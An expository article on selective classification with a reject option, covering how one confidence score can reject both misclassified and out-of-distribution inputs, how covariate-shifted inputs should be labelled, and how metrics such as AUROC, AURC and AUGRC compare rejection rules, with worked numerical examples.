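# Rejecting both misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs with one rule

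## Two kinds of error and the option to reject

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It might assign a photograph to an animal species, a scan to a diagnosis, or a film review to "positive" or "negative". Most classifiers today are neural networks that have learned from labelled examples, and in their plain form they return a class for every input. They can make two kinds of error. The network may pick the wrong class for an input that belongs to a listed class, or the input may belong to no listed class, in which case any answer is wrong. A reject option lets the system withhold its answer. Researchers who study the two errors together ask whether a single rule for withholding answers can deal with both.

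Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a classifier for lions and tigers. Some of its inputs are in-distribution, meaning photographs of lions and tigers that come from the same distribution as the training data. The classifier will misclassify a few of these. Other photographs show a leopard or a car, which are novel inputs because their true class is not among the classifier's labels. The leopard is a near novel input and the car is a far one. In their benchmarks, Kim and colleagues count a novel class as near if it shares a broader category with at least one training class.

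### From an image to a confidence score

Most of a network's layers turn the input into a list of numbers called features. A final linear layer turns the features into logits, one number per class. If z is the list of features and v the list of logits, then v = Wz + b, where W and b are the weights and offsets learned in training. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) studies image networks, including one that produces 768 features per image. That network classifies photographs from the ImageNet-1k collection into 1,000 classes, so its last layer maps 768 features to 1,000 logits.

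Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(v_k) / (exp(v_1) + exp(v_2) + … + exp(v_K))

With wolves added as a third class, a photograph of a lion might produce the logits 4 (lion), 2 (tiger) and 1 (wolf). Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, and dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts "lion". Its softmax confidence, also called maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the largest of the three probabilities, 0.844.

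The confidence depends only on the gaps between the logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change it. The exponential magnifies these gaps. Doubling the three logits to 8, 4 and 2 raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98, although the order of the classes stays the same. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, say this fast growth causes many of the high confidences that networks assign to wrong answers. When they fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%.

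There is still good reason to expect softmax confidence to track ordinary mistakes, because the usual training procedure penalises the network for giving the correct label a low probability. This pushes the outputs towards the true chance of each class given the input. If the outputs matched those chances exactly, the classifier would be wrong on 16% of the in-distribution inputs to which it gave a confidence of 0.84. This reasoning does not extend to novel inputs. The probabilities must sum to one over the listed classes, so when the input is a leopard, the network has to divide all the probability among lion, tiger and wolf. If the leopard's logits were 1, 3.5 and 0.5, the classifier would call it a tiger with a confidence of 0.88, higher than for the correctly recognised lion.

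### Accepting and rejecting

A selective classifier consists of a classifier f, a score S and a threshold t. It returns the prediction f(x) if S(x) is at least t and otherwise rejects the input x. With softmax confidence as the score and a threshold of 0.7, the system accepts the lion at 0.84. It rejects a second, half-hidden lion whose logits of 2, 1.6 and 0.5 give a confidence of 0.53. It also wrongly accepts the leopard at 0.88. A threshold of 0.9 would reject the leopard, but it would also reject the first lion.

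No choice of t avoids this trade-off as long as the score ranks the leopard above the lion. The score has to order the inputs correctly. Its numerical values matter much less, because changing them leaves every decision the same if the order is preserved and the threshold is adjusted to match. The threshold then determines how much the system gives up for safety. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls two extremes inadequate for practical use: a system that answers almost everything with low accuracy, and an accurate one that rarely answers.

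When a system rejects an input, someone or something else has to handle it. Hendrickx and colleagues have in mind a human expert who decides the rejected cases, and this still saves time if there are few of them. *Learning with Rejection* mentions further medical tests, and a telephone system that passes the caller to a customer representative. Where no person can step in quickly enough, the designers can set a safe default in advance, such as having a sorting machine send every rejected item to a holding bin. Each of these options has drawbacks, so a system that rejects freely is not automatically safe.

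### Three groups of inputs

A deployed classifier receives three kinds of input: in-distribution inputs that it classifies correctly, in-distribution inputs that it misclassifies, and novel inputs. Misclassification detection, also known as failure prediction, separates correct from incorrect predictions and assumes that no novel inputs occur. Novelty detection, which most papers call out-of-distribution detection, separates novel inputs from all in-distribution ones, including those the classifier gets wrong. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) define the joint task, selective classification with out-of-distribution data (SCOD), as separating correct predictions from both misclassified and novel inputs.

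| Task | Correct, in-distribution | Misclassified, in-distribution | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | accept | reject | not considered |
| Novelty detection | accept | accept | reject |
| SCOD | accept | reject | reject |

Suppose the animal classifier receives 1,000 photographs. Of these, 800 show lions, tigers or wolves, and the classifier labels 700 of them correctly. The other 200 show something else. A perfect novelty detector accepts all 800 in-distribution photographs, so one accepted answer in eight is wrong. A perfect SCOD system accepts only the 700 that are classified correctly. The two systems differ only on the 100 misclassified photographs, which a score should mark for acceptance in novelty detection but for rejection in SCOD.

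Xia and Bouganis point out that a score can become better at novelty detection by scoring misclassified inputs more like correct ones, but this makes it worse at SCOD. A score that does not separate a misclassified lion from a leopard does SCOD no harm, because the system should reject both. For the joint task, then, it may not matter if a score mixes up ambiguous familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones, though older work often treats this as a defect.

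An input is "novel" here only if its true class is missing from the classifier's list. Many authors use "out-of-distribution" more loosely. Hendrycks and Gimpel, for instance, apply it to product reviews sent to a classifier of film reviews. The labels "positive" and "negative" fit both kinds of review, so the product reviews are covariate-shifted inputs (they look different, but a correct answer exists).

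### Measuring how well a score separates two groups

Two measures recur in this literature. Both compare a group that the system should accept with a group that it should reject. At each threshold, the true positive rate, or recall, is the fraction of the first group that the system accepts, and the false positive rate is the fraction of the second group that it accepts. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC.

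The area equals the probability that a random member of the first group scores higher than a random member of the second, so a useless score gets 50% and a perfect one 100%. For example, suppose three correct predictions have confidences of 0.95, 0.84 and 0.60, and two failures have 0.88 and 0.53. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in four of the six pairs of one correct prediction and one failure, so the AUROC is 67%.

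To measure the false positive rate at 95% recall, the evaluator sets a single threshold so that the system accepts 95% of the inputs it should accept, then reports what fraction of the inputs it should reject also get through. Lower is better. This can be a much harsher test than the AUROC. Xia and Bouganis trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on 200 ImageNet classes and used softmax confidence to separate its correct predictions from its mistakes. The AUROC was 90.4%, but at the threshold that kept 95% of the correct predictions, 52.1% of the mistakes also got through. Keeping nearly all the correct predictions means keeping those with low confidence, and many of the mistakes fall in the same confidence range.

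An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which groups it compares. In *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-Classified Samples*, Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and took novel inputs from another collection, TinyImageNet. With the same network and images, softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 75.6% when scored as a novelty detector and 84.9% when scored on the joint task.

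Comparing the groups two at a time explains the gap. Softmax confidence separated correct predictions from novel inputs with an AUROC of 84.7%, and from misclassified inputs with 85.7%. Between misclassified and novel inputs, its AUROC was 50.6%, which is about chance. That last result lowers the score for novelty detection but doesn't affect the score for SCOD. Cen and colleagues found that every method they tested did better on the joint task, on both images and video. The joint task is still not easy, since an AUROC of 84.9% means that about one pair in seven is in the wrong order.

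### From Chow's rule to the joint task

The reject option is much older than deep learning. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rejection rule for pattern recognition and showed how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a version that assigns a loss to errors and to rejections, and the system rejects an input when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting.

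Chow assumed that all the classes were known in advance. Dalitz (2009) points out in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* that, under this assumption, the only reason to reject an input is doubt about which class is right. In 1993 Dubuisson and Masson named this the ambiguity reject and added a second kind, the distance reject, for an input so far from the training examples that it probably belongs to none of their classes. Hendrickx and colleagues call the second kind novelty rejection, which is now the more common name.

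Rejecting ambiguous inputs and rejecting novel ones require different information. Ambiguity depends on the probability of each class given the input, which a softmax classifier estimates. Novelty depends on how common similar inputs were in the training data, which an ordinary classifier does not learn directly. More training data does not always resolve ambiguity, because two classes may overlap in the available features.

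Dalitz explains that adding an "unknown" class fails because the training data contain no sample of the unknown from which to estimate what that class looks like. Dalitz's application was recognizing characters in old printed documents, where a broken symbol leaves fragments that belong to no class. A method whose class probabilities add up to one divides all the probability for such a fragment among the known classes.

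Hendrycks and Gimpel brought both problems into deep learning with a paper at the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations. They tested softmax confidence as a detector of misclassified inputs and, separately, of out-of-distribution ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 93%, and CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. The wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 80%, so confidence was a poor estimate of the chance of being right even though it ranked inputs well. It did much worse when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. For a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC for detecting weblog text was only 61%.

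*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection (2021)* credits that paper with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes its score as a baseline that is still not trivial to beat. Shin and Kim (October 2026) use the score as the standard baseline for failure prediction.

Although the baseline served both purposes, research on the two tasks developed separately, with different benchmarks. Kim and colleagues argued in 2021 that the tasks were essentially the same and proposed merging them as "unknown detection". When they tested existing methods on the merged task, those that were good at catching misclassifications did poorly on novel inputs, and popular novelty detectors could even make misclassification detection worse. Xia and Bouganis studied the same task a year later and renamed it SCOD, to stress that the whole system's purpose is classification.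 Cen and colleagues call it "unified open-set recognition", after open-set recognition, an older name for novelty detection in a system that must also classify. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) introduced the most recent name, "joint reliability assessment", in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. They report that most work still treats the two problems separately, and they doubt that a single score is enough to solve both.

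## What counts as a failure when the input has shifted but the answer is right

The joint task as defined so far has two kinds of input, in-distribution and novel. A deployed classifier also receives covariate-shifted inputs, such as a pencil sketch of a lion given to a network trained on photographs. The sketch still belongs to one of the network's classes, so the prediction may well be right. Researchers disagree about whether a rejection rule should accept the sketch when the prediction is right, and the choice affects which rules score well in a test.

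### The outlier label and the failure label

To test a rejection rule, an evaluator has to mark each test input as one to accept or one to reject. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, describe two ways of doing this. An outlier label marks an input for rejection if it comes from a different distribution than the training data, whatever the classifier predicts. A failure label marks it for rejection if the classifier's prediction is wrong.

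Their example is an imaginary classifier that tells apes from bears. Its test images include two apes of breeds that the training data lacked, a meerkat, and a house number. The table covers the possible cases.

| Input | Prediction | Outlier label | Failure label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ape of a familiar breed | ape | accept | accept |
| Ape of a familiar breed | bear | accept | reject |
| Ape of an unseen breed | ape | disputed | accept |
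| Ape of an unseen breed | bear | disputed | reject |
| Meerkat | either | reject | reject |
| House number | either | reject | reject |

The meerkat and the house number are easy to judge, since neither "ape" nor "bear" can be right. For the unseen breeds, the evaluator has to decide how unusual an ape must be before it counts as an outlier, and Jaeger and colleagues call that decision highly subjective. They also object to the custom of calling images like the meerkat "near" outliers, because an unseen breed of ape is even nearer, and tests of novelty detectors usually leave such images out.

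Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps and gave them to a ResNet-34. The network classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. There is no obvious step at which the photographs become out-of-distribution. If an evaluator counts them as out-of-distribution from factor 2, a perfect detector rejects four correct predictions at that factor for every wrong one.

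The outlier label is useful in anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier or class labels and an evaluator knows only the input's origin. Jaeger and colleagues direct their criticism at papers whose stated goal is to catch a classifier's mistakes but whose experiments test something else.

### Three sources of error

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, sort a classifier's mistakes into Type A errors on in-distribution inputs, Type B errors on novel inputs, and Type C errors on covariate-shifted inputs. A novel input should be rejected, but knowing that an input has shifted isn't enough to decide whether to reject it, because the classifier gets some shifted inputs right and others wrong. The same is true of in-distribution inputs, though the error rate is usually different.

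They argue that outlier detection is not enough, since even a perfect detector accepts every Type A error. An imperfect one also rejects some correctly classified in-distribution inputs. They aim instead to reject all three types of error with one score. They assume that the inputs at deployment follow some statistical distribution and that an earlier step has removed any stray inputs that don't. Without this assumption, neither coverage nor selective risk would have a definite value.

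Guérin and colleagues measured how much a perfect outlier detector would miss. They used three sets of small images as training data (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN) and paired each with nine sets of outliers. Three of the nine contained novel classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the test images, and three contained adversarial copies, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network fail. Testing two network designs gave 54 scenarios. Since they already knew which images were outliers, they could determine the perfect detector's decisions without building it.

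In the 18 scenarios with novel classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors, and every error it missed was a Type A error. The percentage depends on the mix of images, since adding more novel ones would make Type A errors a smaller share of the total. On shifted and adversarial images, the detector missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct predictions. It never rejected a correct prediction on novel classes, because every prediction on them is wrong.

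### Accepting or rejecting every shifted input

One way to settle the disputed rows of the table is to accept any input whose true class is on the classifier's list. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) proposed this in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They argued that machine learning aims to generalize beyond the training data, and that treating every change of appearance as a warning sign works against that aim. One of their three benchmarks imitates a system that looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The training images come from a single collection, but X-rays from two other sources also count as in-distribution. Bone X-rays and CT scans count as near out-of-distribution.

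They also designed a score to match. It is the log-probability of the network's final features, which mix content with style, minus the log-probability of simple first-layer statistics, which mostly reflect style. If content and style are independent, the subtraction leaves only the content. Independence is a strong assumption for hospital images, where scanner type may well be correlated with how sick the patients are.

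Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, applied the full-spectrum idea to ImageNet. They added corrupted images, artistic renderings and a newly collected test set to the in-distribution side and left the novel images unchanged. Most scores lost more than ten points of AUROC against near novel inputs. With a ResNet-50, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector should not flag the added images, because a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog unknown, and because a system that withholds its answer on flagged images wastes any ability the classifier has to cope with blur.

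Both reasons are sound when the classifier recognizes the blurry dog, but often it doesn't. The ResNet-50 classified 76.2% of the in-distribution images correctly in the standard benchmark but only 54.4% in the full-spectrum version. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept all the in-distribution images in that version, so nearly half of the accepted predictions would be wrong.

Other researchers try to detect the shift itself. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) tests whether generative models, which learn what the training images look like, can tell CIFAR-10 photographs from corrupted copies. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, averaged an AUROC of 48.9%, no better than guessing. An adversarially trained version reached 60.2%. Even a perfect score on this task would not show which corrupted photographs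 the classifier can still recognize.

### Judging an input by the model's own success

One policy accepts every shifted input and the other rejects every one, whichever classifier is in use. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, treat both as special cases of a "model-specific" target. Each test input x with true class y is labeled +1 if the classifier f is right, meaning f(x) = y, and −1 otherwise. The rejection rule has to accept the +1 inputs and reject the −1 inputs. Accepting all shifted inputs would therefore be correct if the classifier got them all right, and rejecting them all would be correct if it got them all wrong.

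Guérin and colleagues had already defined nearly the same target under the name "out-of-model-scope" detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs it classifies correctly. The joint rejection of all three error types that Liang and colleagues presented as new in 2024 is effectively the same task.

To show that neither extreme works, Averly and Chao tested two classifiers on four shifted versions of ImageNet. One was an ordinary ResNet-50, and the other was a ResNet-50 from CLIP, a family of networks trained on images paired with text. They set the softmax threshold so that the system accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet images, then counted how many shifted images it accepted.

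| Shifted images | ResNet-50: correct | ResNet-50: accepted | CLIP: correct | CLIP: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (collected a decade later) | 72.4% | 93.9% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renderings) | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet-A (chosen because a classifier got them confidently wrong) | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

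CLIP classified 61% of the renderings correctly and the ordinary network 36%, so it can be right to accept one system's answer and reject the other's for the same picture. A larger CLIP model classified 87.7% correctly, so rejecting every rendering would discard about seven of its correct answers for each error prevented.

Averly and Chao also report that the more accurate a classifier is on shifted images, the easier it is to pick out the ones it classified correctly. Part of this trend comes from their metric, the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted images that are correct with the share of correct images that are accepted. This score rises with accuracy even if the rule does not separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. A rule that accepts everything gets an F1 score of 53% when 36.2% of the predictions are correct and 93% when 87.7% are.

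### The case for accepting

The argument for accepting a correctly classified shifted input, such as a sketch, is that a rejection rule is meant to let fewer wrong predictions through. Rejecting a correct prediction lowers coverage without preventing a failure.

A score that rejects novel images can also reject many correct predictions on shifted ones. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, set the threshold of each score so that it rejected 75% of a collection of novel images, then counted the correct predictions it also rejected. Among correctly classified images, softmax confidence rejected 18% of the ordinary images, 42% of the renderings and 54% of the corrupted images. ViM, a novelty score that uses both features and logits, rejected 22%, 69% and 85%. The two scores look almost equally good on ordinary images, and the difference appears only when the test includes shifted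 images and counts correct predictions on them as successes.

Not everyone shares the starting premise. Yang and colleagues point out that some developers look for new classes so they can collect examples and teach them to the classifier. These developers aren't interested in a correctly classified sketch, but they aren't interested in a misclassified photograph of a known class either, so the failure label doesn't fit their purpose. The premise does hold for a system meant to avoid wrong answers.

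Nobody knows at deployment which predictions on shifted inputs are correct, but this practical objection applies equally to in-distribution inputs. In both cases, the rule has to act on an estimated chance of error, and the evaluator uses the failure label afterwards to judge how well the rule did.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.5 for a rejection, and the system receives 1,000 of the renderings. Accepting them all gives a total penalty of 638 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 394 for CLIP, while rejecting them all gives 500 for either system. If the rule can't separate the correctly classified renderings from the misclassified ones, it should reject them all for the ordinary network and accept them all for CLIP. Rejecting only the errors would reduce the penalties to 319 and 197.

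### The case for rejecting

Defenders of rejection can reply that a correct answer under unfamiliar conditions may be luck. In the COVID-19 benchmark described above, the two outside sources supply 375 chest X-rays, all from infected patients. A network that answered "infected" for any image from an unfamiliar scanner would therefore be right every time, and a label based only on failure would mark all 375 predictions for acceptance.

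A classifier that relies on this kind of luck will fail once the test is varied enough, and adding healthy patients from the same hospitals would expose the problem. Luck is also a less plausible explanation for correct answers when there are many classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognizes only 24% of sketches, but guessing among 1,000 classes would be right about 0.1% of the time. The worry is most serious for classifiers with two or three classes and little shifted test data, which include many medical systems.

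Another argument is that confidence is untested on shifted inputs, because designers normally set the threshold on in-distribution data. Averly and Chao found that, at a threshold that looked safe on ordinary photographs, the system accepted 65.7% of the sketches, although the ResNet-50 had classified only 24.1% of all the sketches correctly. At least 63% of the accepted predictions were therefore wrong, even if the system accepted every correct one.

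That is a serious fault in the score, but the failure label reveals it, since every one of those wrong predictions counts against the rule. Novelty scores are no safer, even though they are meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. Yang and colleagues ran seven detection scores on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, so no image could be more familiar to them than another. The scores still tended to rate blurred images as novel and noisy ones as familiar, evidently because they were responding to the texture of the images.

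The argument still partly holds when nobody has labelled any shifted data, because the designers can't check the threshold under the new conditions. Rejecting visibly altered inputs is a reasonable precaution until someone has labelled a sample.

Operators want to know when conditions have changed. A hospital that buys a new scanner should find out that its images look different, even if the first hundred diagnoses are correct. But the system can raise an alarm about the scanner without withholding each diagnosis. Guérin and colleagues suggest calling a set of images out-of-distribution when the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This definition makes the shift a property of the set, and operators could watch for it over consecutive inputs. They would need correct labels to measure accuracy, and these often arrive late. In the meantime, a novelty score averaged over a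 day's images might serve as an early warning, without determining whether the system rejects any single image.

### The wrong question, or the wrong tool

More recently, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) accept the goal of detecting outliers but criticize the scores used to do it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, they argue that scores based on logits measure ambiguity instead of novelty. Distances between features have a similar problem, because a network learns only the features that help it separate its own classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard distance score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

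The failure label answers one of their complaints, that softmax confidence flags ambiguous in-distribution images, because many of those images are misclassified anyway. The dogs remain a problem under either label because a network that has learned nothing to distinguish dogs from cats will classify many of them as cats, and changing the label gives the score no new information for detecting those errors.

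### Two hard cases

The first hard case is a corrupted image that the classifier gets right. Yang and colleagues give a mild example, a photograph of an ostrich that a ResNet-50 recognized with nearly 100% confidence. After they zoomed in, the network still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence, and softmax confidence ranked it above 95% of novel images. Three novelty scores ranked the original above 99% of novel images, but the zoomed version above only 84%, 62% and 61%. Under the failure label, the system should accept the zoomed image, which is sensible because it still plainly shows an ostrich.

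Predictions on heavily corrupted images are harder to judge. Guérin and colleagues ask whether one of their brightest pictures, made from a photograph of a dog, still shows a dog. The evaluator keeps the original label, so if the classifier answers "dog", the prediction counts as one to accept, even if a person looking at the altered picture could not confirm it. A good rule might still reject it, because the network was right only 38% of the time at that brightness. Unless something else in the picture supports the answer, it is more likely to be wrong than right. Rejecting this picture would count as a mistake, but rejecting most others like it would count as correct.

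The second hard case is a novel object whose predicted label does no harm. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier that knows only dogs and vehicles and receives a picture of a cat. The classifier may have learned only to separate animals from vehicles. If it answers "dog", the answer is wrong, and both labels mark the cat for rejection. But if the system only has to open a gate for vehicles and keep it shut for animals, "dog" leads to the right action, though the same answer would be a mistake in an animal shelter's records.

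Yang and colleagues kept classes like this out of their benchmark because the correct verdict was unclear, but the designer of the gate can't avoid them. The designer can keep the two classes and assign a very small penalty to calling a cat a dog, or rename the "dog" class "animal". With the new name, the cat is a covariate-shifted input rather than a novel one, and the classifier's answer is correct.

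## Measuring errors and novel inputs on one curve

Once every test input has a failure label, an evaluator can count misclassified and novel inputs together. The AUROC can use the same labels, but it measures only how well a score orders the inputs. The number of failures a rejection rule accepts also depends on how many failures the test set contains. A risk-coverage curve reflects both the ordering and the number of failures.

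### Building the curve

The evaluator sorts the N test inputs from most to least confident and accepts them one at a time. After k inputs the coverage is k/N, counted over all inputs, novel ones included. The selective risk is the fraction of those k inputs that are failures. If e_i is 1 when the input in position i is a failure and 0 otherwise, then

R_k = (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_k) / k

A good score keeps this risk near zero until the system has accepted most of the correct predictions. At full coverage the risk equals the overall failure rate, whatever the score. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the N values, and lower is better:

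AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / N

Traub, Bungert and colleagues call AURC the most common summary of a selective classifier across all thresholds in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). *ShiftGuard* (2026) still reports it for image classifiers, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports it for language models.

Inputs with equal scores have no natural order, so *ShiftGuard* averages the risk over random orderings within each tied group. Ties can be common. Jaeger and colleagues found that 32-bit arithmetic rounded about 82% of one large network's confidences on CIFAR-10 to exactly 1, which erased their order. For the same network and images, switching to 64-bit numbers lowered the AURC of softmax confidence from 0.0035 to 0.00095.

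Traub and colleagues keep the horizontal axis and change the denominator. Their generalized risk is the share of all N inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong:

G_k = (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_k) / N

The average of G_1 to G_N is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). For a patient whose diagnosis the system has already accepted, selective risk is the chance that the diagnosis is wrong. Generalized risk is the chance that the next input will become an undetected failure, before anyone knows whether the system will accept it.

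### Ten inputs, two scores

Suppose a test set has six correct predictions (C), two errors on in-distribution inputs (E) and two novel inputs (N). From most to least confident, score A orders them CCCCNCECEN and score B orders them NCCCCCCEEN.

| Inputs accepted | A: selective risk | A: generalized risk | B: selective risk | B: generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
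| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.164 | 0.13 | 0.358 | 0.16 |

Score A has the lower area on both measures. B's AURC is more than twice A's, while its AUGRC is about a quarter higher. A perfect ordering of these ten inputs would give an AURC of 0.113 and an AUGRC of 0.10, and a random ordering would average 0.40 and 0.22. B is therefore hardly better than random by AURC but halfway between random and perfect by AUGRC.

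B makes one bad mistake, at the top of its ranking, and orders everything else perfectly. A system that accepts at least five of the ten inputs would never do worse with B than with A, and would do better if it accepted seven. A's advantage comes entirely from the first four rows.

### Why one confident failure weighs so much

A failure in position t is among the accepted inputs at every step from t to N. It adds 1/t to the selective risk at step t, 1/(t+1) at the next step, and so on down to 1/N. Its contribution to AURC is therefore

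(1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N) / N

With ten inputs, a failure adds 0.293 to AURC if it is ranked first and 0.01 if it is ranked last. B's top-ranked novel input accounts for 82% of its AURC. A failure at rank t adds 1/N to the generalized risk at every step from t onward, so it contributes (N − t + 1)/N² to AUGRC. With ten inputs, this contribution falls in equal steps from 0.10 for first place to 0.01 for last.

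The imbalance in AURC grows with the size of the test set. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC is the ordinary error rate with each failure weighted by −ln(1 − G), where G is the fraction of inputs with equal or lower confidence. The weights average 1 but have no upper limit. Among 10,000 inputs, a failure with the highest confidence weighs about 14 times as much as one with the median confidence, while in AUGRC it weighs twice as much.

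These few heavily weighted failures can be the least trustworthy ones in the test set. Traub and colleagues compared two systems on CIFAR-10, one of which had the more accurate classifier and the better ranking but the worse AURC. Of its 446 errors, four very confident ones produced the first four peaks in its risk curve. The images behind both systems' most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so part of the difference in AURC may have come from labelling mistakes.

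Heavy weights on early failures make some sense if a system will answer only the few inputs it is most confident about, because each early failure is then a large part of what its users see. But an evaluator who knows the system will be used this way can look directly at the left end of the curve. For a system that will answer most of its inputs, AUGRC better describes the consequences of failures.

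### Five requirements and what changed in practice

Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds:

1. It responds to both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.
2. It improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
3. It judges a ranking by its distance from the best possible order, as the AUROC does.
4. It works with any confidence score, including one computed outside the classifier.
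5. It works with other definitions of error than plain right or wrong.

AURC breaks the second and third requirements because of its weights. The AUROC breaks the first, second and fifth. AUGRC meets all five, and for plain right-or-wrong errors it has a simple formula. If a is the share of all test inputs that the classifier gets right, and the AUROC compares those inputs with all failures,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

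This is half the probability that two randomly drawn inputs are either both failures, or one failure and one correct prediction with the failure having the higher confidence. In the ten-input example, a is 0.6 and the AUROC is 87.5% for A and 75% for B, so the formula gives 0.11 for A and 0.14 for B. The averages in the table are 0.02 higher because the formula treats coverage as continuous. This gap shrinks as the test set grows.

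Traub and colleagues tested whether the choice of measure matters by ranking 13 confidence scores on six image data sets, using 500 random resamples of each test set. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six data sets. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, one score moved from eighth place to third.

The values were often close. That third-placed score had an AUGRC of 0.00440 and the fourth-placed one 0.00456, a difference of about one undetected failure in 6,000 inputs. The six main tests contained no novel inputs. When the researchers trained networks on house numbers and used CIFAR-10 photographs as the novel inputs, all 13 scores ranked in the same order under AURC and AUGRC, probably because each failure has less effect on the result when there are thousands of them. The case against AURC is therefore strongest for accurate classifiers on familiar data, where failures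 are few.

### What the variants hold fixed

AURC and AUGRC treat an accepted error and an accepted novel input the same. If the novel input in A's fifth place and the error in its seventh swapped positions, both areas would stay the same, even if one kind of failure did far more harm. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves for language models that two systems can have equal selective risk at every coverage while their errors do different amounts of harm, and that the ranking of two systems can reverse once the evaluator accounts for harm.

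Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, deal with this by giving each kind of failure its own weight. Their joint risk is

[(1 − c) · accepted errors + c · accepted novel inputs] / all accepted inputs

They plot it against the share of inputs rejected and measure the area under the curve. In their main experiments c is 0.75, so accepting a novel input counts three times as much as accepting an error. With that weight, the area for the ten inputs is 0.088 for A and 0.241 for B. Swapping A's novel input and error as described above would now lower its area to 0.070.

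Xia and Bouganis use the same kind of weighted risk but plot it against recall, the share of correct predictions that the system accepts. This compares systems when they give users the same number of right answers. Counting every failure as 1, A has an average risk of 0.069 over the six recall levels and B has 0.265. But to keep all six correct predictions, A must accept eight inputs, including two failures, for a risk of 0.25, while B must accept seven, including one failure, for a risk of 0.14. The risk at a high recall is therefore useful alongside the area under the curve, and Xia and Bouganis also report it at 95% recall.

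Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) measure the two kinds of failure separately in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*. They compute the risk only over accepted in-distribution inputs, and they require the system to accept at least a set share of in-distribution inputs and at most a set share of novel ones. Suppose it must accept at least six of the eight in-distribution inputs and at most one of the two novel ones. Score A meets both limits with one error among the six, and score B meets them with none. If the system may not accept any novel inputs, A can still answer four inputs correctly, while B can't answer any.

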